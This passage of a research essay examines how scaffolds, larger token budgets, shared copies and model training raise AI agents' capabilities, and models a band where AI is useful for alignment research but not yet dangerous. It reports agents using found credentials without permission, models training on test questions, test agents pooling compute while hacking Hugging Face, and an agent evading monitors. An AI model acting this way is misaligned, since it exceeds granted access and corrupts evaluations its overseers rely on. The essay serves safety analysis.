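A SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks. Later agents can improve their tools much faster. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Live-SWE-agent writes new tools during a task, without a separate practice period, and solved 77.4% of the same kind of SWE-bench tasks using Gemini 3 Pro. Other successors changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how productive all its descendants are.

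The original system also had a part that the agents could not alter, the procedure its designers had written to turn test records into an instruction for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite that procedure too. The new system improved about as much at programming as its predecessor. It also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots, where earlier self-improving systems had struggled without special adaptation. Its agents developed a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance, which helped when the researchers moved the agents to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

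The agents' paper-reviewing task still had an answer key, since they were predicting which papers a conference had accepted, although reviewing papers sounds closer to research judgement than fixing bugs does. *Hyperagents* also notes that it has not shown improvement that speeds itself up. The tasks, the scoring and the models inside the agents all stayed fixed.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models. Each model started with a 49-line scaffold that did little more than let it run commands. It attempted 60 tasks drawn from five tests, read the full records and grades, and then edited the scaffold it was running in. It did this five times, with new tasks each time. The models had almost no internet access, so they could not look up how other people build scaffolds.

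On tasks they had not practised, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.95 percentage points and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, gained 5.26. Both ended within about a point of their scores in Codex and Claude Code, which teams of engineers had built. Evaluators who use a bare loop therefore miss these gains, while those who test a model in its company's best scaffold have probably covered most of what it could build for itself in five rounds.

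The gains varied widely between tests. On five tests not used in the practice, GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold scored about 12.5 points higher on average than the original, but most of that gain came from one document-search test, and scores on the other four barely changed. When Xu gave the model two more rounds of practice on a different test, its score on the tasks involving images rose by another 10 points. An agent that does one kind of work for months might adapt its tools to that work much more than a general test would suggest.

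Weaker models get little from writing their own scaffolds. GLM-5.3-Flash gained less than two points, which could have been chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower than it started. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that the small GPT-5-Nano lost about two-thirds of its performance when it tried to write tools during its tasks. So a developer can't use results from small models to rule out a gain in large ones.

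Rules about AI self-improvement often cover only retraining of the model. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that such rules miss an important kind of change. They hypothesize that rewriting the scaffold lets an agent find solutions it couldn't reach before, even with the same weights. The fixed weights eventually limit the agent's capability, but that capability can change a great deal before reaching the limit. They recommend that auditors track changes to the scaffold as well as the model.

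### Spending more on each problem

To work for longer, an agent needs a larger token allowance or access to a machine that runs the model, but no engineering skill.

AISI's experiments are useful evidence here because the testers did so little. Besides allowing larger budgets and repeated attempts, they only had the models summarise their earlier work when it became too long. McFadyen and colleagues kept the methods simple to find a lower bound on what extra running time can elicit. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking exercise that the best models could complete 80% of the time, from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. An attacker, or an agent with access to somebody's account, could have got this improvement by paying for more tokens, without knowing anything more about hacking or AI.

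The price was low. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget $T$ added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate $s$:

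$$s(T) \approx s_0 + b \log_2\frac{T}{T_0}.$$

Here $s_0$ is the success rate at a starting budget $T_0$, and $b$ is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so $b$ is about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. At the prices AISI paid, one attempt would cost between $250 and $1,500. This quickly becomes expensive for evaluators, who have to repeat many tasks many times to get a reliable average, but an agent that needs to succeed only once can afford it much more easily.

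A research agent may control compute worth that much. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, an experiment that uses 100 of them for a day costs $4,800, and 1% of that would pay for almost five of AISI's average attempts. But the agent would need more than chips to do extra thinking. It would also need its own weights to run on them, an account with a company that hosts the model, or a different model whose weights are public. A developer can make spare chips much less useful to its research agents by keeping the weights away from them.

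Standard tests don't try to measure all of this. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its main measure of hacking ability because, without the limit, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can manage. AISI acknowledges that the limit and its simple scaffold make the results understate what the models can do. A deployed agent with a larger token allowance should therefore beat its test score.

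How much larger the allowance must be depends on the length of the job. AISI compared the number of tokens $T$ that agents needed with the time $h$ that a skilled person would take, for both hacking and software engineering, and found

$$T \propto h^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0.$$

A task that takes a person 40 times as long therefore needs about 13 to 40 times as many tokens. On an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not.

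Extra time helps less when the agent can't tell whether it has succeeded, as the results on Humanity's Last Exam showed, and it can also hurt performance. On medical questions without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues saw some models replace a good answer with a worse one.

Researchers disagree about how soon longer runs stop helping. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that their performance plateaued. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although by smaller and smaller amounts. One likely reason is that the first study excluded methods that compress an agent's history, while AISI used one. If so, an agent that can write itself good notes can make better use of a large token budget.

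### Sharing results between copies

Once a long run slows down, the same tokens may do more good in several fresh attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* measures this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which a 400-point advantage means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose one group of copies makes $k$ times as many independent attempts at a problem as another. The best attempt overall is then $k$ times as likely to come from the larger group, which gives it a rating advantage of

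$$400\log_{10} k.$$

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points. A single agent that learns from its mistakes can gain more than this at first, but its gain per tenfold increase eventually falls below 400. After that, an agent that could access more computing power would do better to start new copies than to continue alone.

The agent would have to recognise the best result to benefit from those copies. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found that models had persistent trouble with this, often producing a correct answer in one attempt and then choosing a different one. McFadyen and colleagues found in a small trial that a model acting as judge could recover much of the loss on some tests, so this limit may not last. Parallel attempts also helped least on tasks where a model has to build something up step by step, as most research requires, and most on questions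 it can answer in one go.

Copies of the same model are also likely to fail on the same tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 tasks. There was at least one task that no agent solved, and a majority failed on 23 tasks, or 42%. Some of those tasks may have been hard for any model, so the count doesn't prove that the agents shared the same blind spots. But it does show that a vote among copies can achieve little when most of them are wrong. The researchers also point out that choosing the best of several agents' answers can never beat what the best single agent would eventually achieve, only reach it sooner.

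That ceiling applies to copies that work separately and compare answers at the end. Copies that read each other's notes can start from one another's discoveries, which has much the same effect as giving one agent a longer run and a better memory. Agents can also do this when they run different models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an agent that built on a different model's progress against the same computer system, saving time and money.

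This requires a place where agents can leave information that other agents will find. Research agents usually have one because they share code, data and experimental results as part of their work. A company can separate the agents, but it then loses some of the benefit of running many at once.

### Training another model

An agent that can train models could make itself a specialised assistant, or perhaps an improved version of itself. It would need chips, a model's weights, suitable data, and a way to measure progress.

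In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents can do this. They gave each agent a small "base" model, which predicts text but has not been trained as an assistant, and asked it to improve the model's score on one test. The agent had ten hours, one H100 chip and internet access, but no starting code or training data. It could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The full experiment combined four base models with seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, tool use, writing and medicine.

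The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1%, about two-thirds of the agent's gain.

Agents did far better on narrow jobs. One trained a small Google model to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had the advantage of training for a single test, whereas Google needed its version to be good at many things. An agent building a tool for one purpose has the same advantage. The chip time for each attempt cost at most about $30.

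Progress was also fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% three months after that. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that have since raised results further by giving the agent more structure, such as separate procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks that developers can use to make a model better at training models. The model would then have skills that once depended on a special scaffold, and would keep them wherever it ran. By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) was comparing agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol with such specialised systems on the same 28 combinations of model and test.

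The agents' main weakness was that they rarely changed strategy. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared each training experiment with the next one in the same run, across 1,338 runs of PostTrainBench. The agents switched to a different training method, source of data or sequence of stages in only 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1%. Claude Code usually began by adjusting all of a model's weights and Codex by adjusting a small part of them, whatever the task, and both then spent the remaining time on details.

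Lim and colleagues tried several remedies with Claude Opus 4.6 as it trained one small base model, including a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent to review its results. With these, its models closed 75.1% of the gap between the base model and the developer's own version, up from 48.6%. But the agent accepted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy. Extra thinking did not help with strategy either. On the hardest mathematics test, about 14 million more tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been luck.

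A single instruction from a person worked better. When someone told the agent halfway through to change its strategy, the resulting model scored up to 17.44 points higher than one produced from the same starting point, in the same remaining time, without the instruction. The agent could carry out the new plan once it had one. On this kind of work, evaluators who use the agent and also correct its strategy can therefore get better results than the agent gets on its own.

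This advantage may not last, because Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models. Lim and colleagues chose it over Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 after the newer models gave erratic results or trained on the test questions in early trials. Their findings show how one older model worked when it followed the rules, but not whether a newer one would reconsider its strategy more often.

None of these agents trained a model close to its own size. The base models had at most about 4 billion parameters, and improving a leading model would take many more chips as well as access to weights that developers guard closely. An agent doing alignment research might get that access legitimately, for example to study how fine-tuning changes a model like itself. If it had aims of its own, a model it trained might not share them, which is a version of the problem developers face.

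### With and without the developer's permission

In the scaffold and training experiments, researchers told the agents to raise a score and let them change their tools or train a model to do it. The results are good evidence that a model can increase its own capability when someone asks it to. They are much weaker evidence about an agent pursuing its own ends, because many such ends have no score to measure progress. An agent learning to avoid a monitor, for example, would need to know which attempts the monitor had noticed, and a single failure might get it shut down. Breaking into a computer system is easier to practise, since the agent can see whether it got in.

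An agent with its own ends could, however, sometimes pursue them with the tools it had built for its job, since a better memory, a second attempt and a review of its own work are useful for almost anything. It is hard to predict how much of the benefit would carry over. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench helped nearly as much on Polyglot as the one it developed on Polyglot itself, but scores hardly improved on four of Xu's five unfamiliar tests. None of these researchers gave an agent a hidden aim alongside a real research job and measured how much capability it could gain for that aim.

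An agent can also exceed its tested capability even if everyone follows the rules and the model has no bad intentions. Suppose evaluators test a model in a plain loop with 2.5 million tokens per task. Its users then let it use 50 million, and over several weeks it improves its notes, adds a review step and shares results with other copies. The company would then be relying on precautions it chose for a less capable system, and an employee who wanted to misuse the agent would have a more capable one.

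The company can deal with this case fairly directly. It knows how many tokens the agent uses, and it can record every change to the scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine project did. Evaluators can then repeat their tests with the agent's actual tools and budget whenever either has changed substantially. Retesting costs money and may slow the research, but the agent has no reason to resist it.

An agent that acts against its developer's wishes is harder to test, because the evaluators may not know what resources it is using. In a small example from PostTrainBench, some agents found credentials for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. The agents were still trying to do their assigned task, but the services gave them extra computing power.

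A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents pooled work and computing power across separate evaluations while breaking into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this pooling made them far more capable than any one agent might have been alone. OpenAI later announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

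Experts disagreed about whether to call this going rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the AI did what it was asked to do, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, replies that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Both descriptions can be true. An agent with no goal beyond its assignment may take extra computing power to finish it, and still become more capable than its developer tested or intended.

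A developer therefore can't assume that an agent with a harmless goal will stay within its allowance. Generalization-bounding elicitation, which is meant to bound what a model might do by itself, would have to include all the computing power and other copies of itself that the agent could plausibly reach, with or without permission.

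## How each choice moves the threshold and narrows the band

Elicitation makes a model dangerous at a lower test score, but it can also make the model useful at a lower score, because researchers who want help with alignment can write scaffolds and pay for more running time too. The effect on the usable band depends on which of the two scores falls more.

### The width formula

Gains from elicitation often multiply. If a better scaffold doubles the length of tasks a model can complete, and extra running time doubles it again, the model can complete tasks four times as long. A logarithmic scale turns this multiplication into addition by counting doublings, so the two improvements add one doubling each, for a total of two.

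On such a scale, let $U$ be the capability that alignment research needs and $w$ the elicitation gain that researchers can achieve in that work. A model that scores below $U$ on the standard test can still be useful, because researchers will add $w$ to its score. The lower edge of the band is therefore $U - w$.

Let $D$ be the capability at which a particular actor could cause a catastrophe despite the precautions, and $g$ that actor's elicitation gain in the harmful work. The upper edge is $D - g$, and the width of the band is

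$$W = (D - g) - (U - w) = (D - U) - (g - w).$$

Here $D - U$ is the distance between useful and dangerous before any elicitation, and $g - w$ is how much more the dangerous actor gains than the researchers do. If both gain equally, the two edges move down together and the band stays the same width.

When several actors could cause a catastrophe, the band ends at the lowest of their upper edges:

$$\text{upper edge} = \min_i\,(D_i - g_i).$$

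The actor with the largest gain doesn't always set this edge, because some actors need more capability than others to do serious harm.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula works. Suppose a score of zero means a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and each additional point doubles that length. Alignment research requires $U = 5$, or 32-hour tasks. A catastrophe requires $D = 9$, or 512-hour tasks, which take about 13 working weeks. Researchers gain $w = 1$, so models become useful at a score of 4, or 16-hour tasks.

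| Reference actor | Gain $g$ | Upper edge | Upper edge as task length | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's evaluators | 1 | 8 | 256 hours | 4 |
| Outside attackers | 2.5 | 6.5 | About 91 hours | 2.5 |
| Deployed agent | 3 | 6 | 64 hours | 2 |

A developer that used its own evaluators as the reference actor would approve a model with a score of 7. Attackers could raise that model's score to 9.5, and the agent could raise its own score to 10, both above the dangerous level of 9. If any actor could gain 5 doublings, the upper edge would fall to 4 and the band would disappear.

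A gain of about 3 doublings is plausible for some kinds of work. AISI's larger token budgets let models complete hacking exercises about seven times as long, a gain of $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ doublings. This result covers only hacking, and the gain in other harmful work could be much smaller.

### From doublings to months

METR's time horizon makes it possible to estimate how long models would take to cross a band of a given width. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of success is roughly

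$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length at which the chance is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. A two-hour horizon also means two hours for a capable newcomer, since the professionals METR hires don't know the project beforehand.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on METR's data as of October 2026, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 104 to 158. METR's own announcement of its current task suite supports this figure: in January, METR (2026) calculated 131 days for the same period. It also found 196 days for the whole period from 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. The widths in the example would last for these numbers of months:

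| Doubling time | Evaluators (4 doublings) | Attackers (2.5) | Agent (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days, since 2019 | 26 | 16 | 13 |
| 129 days, since 2023 | 17 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 89 days, since 2024 | 12 | 7 | 6 |

Changing the reference actor from the evaluators to the agent therefore halves the time available, and the choice of trend matters about as much. The tasks in the test matter too. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's older set of tasks and 131 days on the newer one.

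The pace of progress is easier to establish than the capability of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) in either direction. Such an error wouldn't change the band's width if it shifted both edges equally, but it would still matter to a developer who had set the danger threshold by another method and wanted to know whether a particular model was below it.

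The estimates in months also assume that models improve smoothly, but companies release them in steps. In Metavert's figures, the time horizon rose from about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 1.3 doublings, enough to move a model more than halfway across the agent's band in one release. The developer might never have a model near the middle of the band to study.

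It might also have trouble telling where its model was in the band. The confidence interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. That is 2.7 doublings, which is wider than the agent's whole band. METR warned that its suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, the lower edge of the band in the example. In November METR added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

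AI's contribution to AI research could shorten all of these periods. If the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic applied fully to the time horizon, the agent's band would last a little over four months instead of 8.5. That estimate is probably too short, because METR measured Anthropic's pace on a different index, and the 129-day trend already includes some models from early 2026. But Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as models improve. In that case, models would move through the upper part of the band, where the developer most needs time, faster than through the lower part.

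The number of months is how long the newest models would stay inside the band if companies kept improving them at the usual rate. A company could keep using an older model for alignment research for years after stronger ones appear, although elicitation would keep improving and could eventually make the older model dangerous too.

### Changing the numbers

An agent's ability to build its own tools may help with alignment research as much as with anything harmful. If the agent's full gain of 3 also applies to that research, then $w = 3$, the lower edge falls from 4 to 2, and the agent's band is again 4 doublings wide.

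The danger threshold is still 6, however. The band is wider because weaker models have become useful, and stronger ones are no safer than before. At 129 days per doubling, researchers could start using models for alignment research about eight and a half months earlier. A company that still waited until its models scored 4 would get no benefit from the wider band.

Changing $D$ can matter as much as changing $g$. Some attackers need more than a capable model, such as laboratory equipment or people inside the target organisation. If lacking these raises their $D$ to 10, their upper edge rises from 6.5 to 7.5. The agent still sets the edge at 6, now by a wider margin.

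Theft could have the opposite effect. If a thief, who has no monitoring to get past, could cause a catastrophe with a capability of only 8, the attackers' edge would fall to 5.5. Attackers would then set the danger threshold even though they gain less from elicitation than the agent does.

The formula also shows why improving one precaution can help less than expected. Suppose better monitoring raises the agent's $D$ from 9 to 10 but changes nothing for attackers. The agent's upper edge rises from 6 to 7, but the attackers' edge stays at 6.5, so the band grows by only half a doubling. To gain the other half, the developer would also have to make the weights harder to steal.

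### Where the subtraction breaks down

Adding and subtracting gains makes sense only if each step on the scale represents the same increase in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI meets this requirement. Tests can usually rank models correctly, but they can't show how much better one model is than another. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. This is a good reason not to measure capability in hours, but it doesn't prove that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step in capability.

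Some doublings of task length add much less difficulty than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, each doubling added roughly the same difficulty. Doublings may therefore be a tolerable unit for today's best models, although METR has had few very long tasks to test this.

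Part of the analysis doesn't require the test's scale to have equal steps. If evaluators could find the test score at which each actor reaches a dangerous capability, they could rank those scores and check whether the lowest was above the band's lower edge. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change the answer. A developer therefore needs less information to learn whether the band exists, and which actor's score sets its upper edge, than to calculate its width.

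Gains from different sources may not simply add together either. A thief could let a stolen model build its own tools, which would combine the attackers' gain of 2.5 with the agent's gain of 3. These gains probably overlap, because a good scaffold and more running time contribute to both. If they didn't overlap and simply added, the total would be 5.5 and no band would remain.

The standard score also already includes some elicitation. METR chooses a scaffold for each model and adjusts it on practice tasks before the main test, so counting that work again in $g$ would set the danger threshold too low. When METR changed its testing software, GPT-4o's measured horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes, or about 0.6 of a doubling. A threshold based on scores from the old software would need adjusting for the new software.

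But two kinds of elicitation can also strengthen each other. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that since the start of 2026, OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text four to ten times faster than before, but two general measures of capability show no matching jump. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, and that using it better can raise test scores even when prediction hardly improves. If a thief's fine-tuning taught a model to make better use of long runs, the combined gain could be larger than the sum of the gains from fine-tuning and long runs separately.

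Elicitation can also help the same actor much more in some kinds of work than in others. Newsroom America reports that METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research needs this kind of judgement. If elicitation improves alignment research less than it improves hacking, $g$ is larger than $w$ and the band is narrower.

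The gap between tests and ordinary work could narrow the band further. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed, a difference of more than 5 doublings. The comparison converts scores from another index into task lengths, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But even a smaller gap would narrow the band if alignment research resembled ordinary work and the dangerous task resembled the test, because the lower edge would rise while the upper edge stayed where it was. If real attacks were as messy as ordinary work, both edges would rise and the width would change little.

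Researchers may also need more reliable results than attackers do, because checking research results is slow, while an attacker can keep trying until something works. Metavert notes that for recent models the 80% horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 2 to 3.3 doublings. If alignment research needs 80% reliability and the $U$ of 5 assumed a 50% success rate, the lower edge would rise from 4 to between 6 and 7.3, which alone would eliminate the agent's entire band.

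A model can also be reliable at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR's example is a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model that is below the danger threshold on average might therefore be fully reliable at the one task an attacker cares about.

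Finally, the formula treats $g$ as a constant, although stronger models may gain more from elicitation. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* and Xu's experiments both found that weak models got little or nothing from building their own tools. Written reasoning may also help stronger models more. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that leading models have a horizon of only about three minutes when they must answer without written reasoning, and that this horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's horizons, which allow written reasoning, have recently doubled almost three times a year, though METR used different tasks.

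Suppose an actor's gain rises by $k$ doublings for each doubling in the model's test score. Each step up the scale then brings the actor $1 + k$ steps closer to danger, and the band shrinks to

$$W' = \frac{W}{1 + k},$$

where $W$ is the width calculated with the actor's gain at the lower edge. If the agent gains 3 at the lower edge and $k = 0.5$, its band is 1.3 doublings wide instead of 2, or about five and a half months. A growing $w$ would not offset this. Once a model has reached the lower edge, extra gains make it more useful to researchers but do not move the edge. Evaluators who measured $g$ on a weaker model and assumed that it would stay the same would therefore set the danger threshold too high.

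### What is left of the attacker's skill

A research-capable model can supply much of the elicitation skill that an attacker lacks. If $a$ is the attacker's own skill at elicitation and $m$ is the model's, the skill available for the work is roughly

$$\max(a, m).$$

Experts get much more out of a model than novices do while $m$ is low, but the difference mostly disappears once $m$ exceeds $a$ for both groups.

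In the invented example, suppose 1.5 of the attackers' 2.5 doublings come from their skill. Novices with the same access and computing power would gain only 1 doubling, and their upper edge would be 8. If the model could supply the missing skill, that edge would fall to 6.5. At 129 days per doubling, models would become dangerous when used by novices about six months sooner than a developer had expected.

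Some evidence already supports this. AISI's testers got their large gains in hacking mainly by letting models use more tokens, and in Xu's experiment GPT-5.6 Sol built itself a scaffold almost as good as a professional one. Cotra estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, which suggests that models can do much of the work even for experts.

But Anthropic's researchers still choose what to work on, and an expert who directs agents well might keep an advantage over a novice who doesn't. Lim and colleagues found that one instruction from a person to change strategy could improve an agent's results considerably, but a novice might not notice that the agent needed it. METR's poor results with AI-designed evaluations are also relevant because an agent without a good test of progress can use up a large budget on changes that don't help.

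Elicitation skill will therefore probably lose importance first in work where success can be measured quickly and clearly, such as breaking into computers. It may matter for longer where results are slow or hard to interpret. An attacker's practical skills, such as handling dangerous materials in a laboratory, belong in $D$, and a model that writes better scaffolds does not automatically provide them.

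Attackers need some things a model can't supply, such as computing power and access to the weights they want to fine-tune. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added about 0.65 of a doubling in task length. If that rate continued, a gain of 5 doublings, enough to close the band in the example, would take about 200 times AISI's standard budget, or roughly 500 million tokens. At the average price AISI paid, one attempt would cost about $100, so money might not be much of a limit for a single break-in. This estimate extrapolates to ten times the largest budget in that test, and longer runs may stop helping before then.

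An attacker's access, computing power and time are easier to describe than their skill. If evaluators specify, for example, full access to the weights, 500,000 chip-hours and six months of work, another team can repeat the test under the same conditions. Evaluators could let the model do the elicitation itself and have experts step in when it gets stuck, so that the result covers both novices and skilled attackers.

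Time is the hardest of these to reproduce, because evaluators can't use techniques that nobody has invented yet. Suppose someone steals a model with a score of 6. With the attackers' gain of 2.5 it reaches 8.5, just short of the dangerous level. If new techniques add half a doubling a year, it reaches 9 after one year. For a threshold to hold for $T$ years after a theft, with gains growing by $r$ doublings a year, the attackers' upper edge has to be

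$$D - g - rT.$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $T = 2$, it falls from 6.5 to 5.5, which is below the agent's edge of 6.

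## Should the strongest actor set the threshold?

A developer could lower the threshold from 6 to 5.5 in case the model is stolen, or leave it at 6 on the grounds that nobody will steal it. Should a threshold assume the most capable actor that exists, or only actors who can get access to the model?

The argument for letting the strongest actor set the threshold is that the harm a model can do depends on what anyone with access to it can achieve. Tests based on a weaker actor would understate that harm, and a resulting catastrophe couldn't be undone. "Strongest" here means whoever becomes dangerous at the lowest test score.

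AI companies' thresholds for hacking mostly concern help for people with little skill. They generally leave out the most skilled and best-resourced hacking groups, which may be capable of the greatest harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes this pattern in its comparison of thresholds from the forum's members, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum suggests that the most skilled groups may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms.

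A state with nuclear weapons can cause a catastrophe without any AI model. Taken literally, the strongest-actor argument would therefore put every model over the danger threshold, whatever its test score, and no model would ever be safe enough to use. To avoid this, the threshold has to count only the harm that a model adds. Amazon's threshold for hacking already works this way, since it concerns help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". By this measure, the actor who matters most may be a mid-sized group that a model enables to do something it otherwise couldn't. For AI research, it may still be a powerful state, which has the chips to use a stolen model.

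### When caution is also risky

The permanence of a catastrophe is a good reason for caution, but probabilities still matter, because a developer that refuses to use a model may also make a catastrophe more likely. The model might have done alignment research that would have prevented one later.

Let $q$ be the chance that the strongest actor gets hold of the model, and $h$ the chance that this actor then causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. Let $b$ be the amount by which the model's alignment research lowers the chance of a later catastrophe. If both catastrophes would be equally bad and equally permanent, using the model is the safer choice when

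$$b > q \times h.$$

Suppose $h$ is 10% and $b$ is one percentage point. If $q$ is 2%, the risk from theft is 0.2%, and the developer should use the model. If $q$ is 30%, the risk is 3%, and the developer should not use it. The strongest actor is equally capable in both cases, so the decision can't depend on capability alone.

A defender of the strongest-actor rule can reply that the company would estimate all three numbers itself, and that it wants to run the model. Nobody has measured $b$, and a company could easily persuade itself that its alignment research is worth a good deal. A fixed rule leaves less room for this bias. This is probably the best argument for the rule, although outside reviewers could also help correct biased estimates.

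A fixed rule still needs a time limit, so its threshold can't assume the strongest actor imaginable. The attackers' upper edge, $D - g - rT$, falls as the number of years $T$ grows. If gains grow by half a doubling a year, it drops from 6.5 to the lower edge of 4 in five years. A developer that assumed a longer period could never use any model for alignment research, and no experiment could show how much an adversary with unlimited time would gain.

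Someone who defends letting the strongest actor set the threshold might accept it even if it leaves no range of capability where a model is useful but not dangerous. If honest assumptions lead to that result, developers should want to know before they rely on models for alignment research. This argument holds only if the assumed actor could obtain the model. Otherwise, the developer gives up useful research to protect against someone who would never have had the model.

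### How soon a free model catches up

A stolen model also adds less harm if the thief could have downloaded a similar one. The closer open models are to the best closed ones, the less harm the theft adds.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

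Other sources estimate a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026 and an October finding that open models trail by 6 to 7 months in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the hacking lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data on task length and got 4.4 months.

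| Estimate | What it compares | Lag | Approximate lag in doublings of task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General capability | 93 days | 0.7 |
| Epoch AI, May | General capability | 4 months | 0.9 |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | 0.8 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | 1.4 to 1.7 |

The last column assumes a doubling every 129 days, except for Mozilla's figure, which comes from its own estimate that closed models complete tasks 1.74 times as long. The conversion is rough because most of these lags come from tests that don't measure task length. None of the estimates measures AI research ability directly. Mozilla's is probably the closest, since METR's tasks involve long stretches of technical work.

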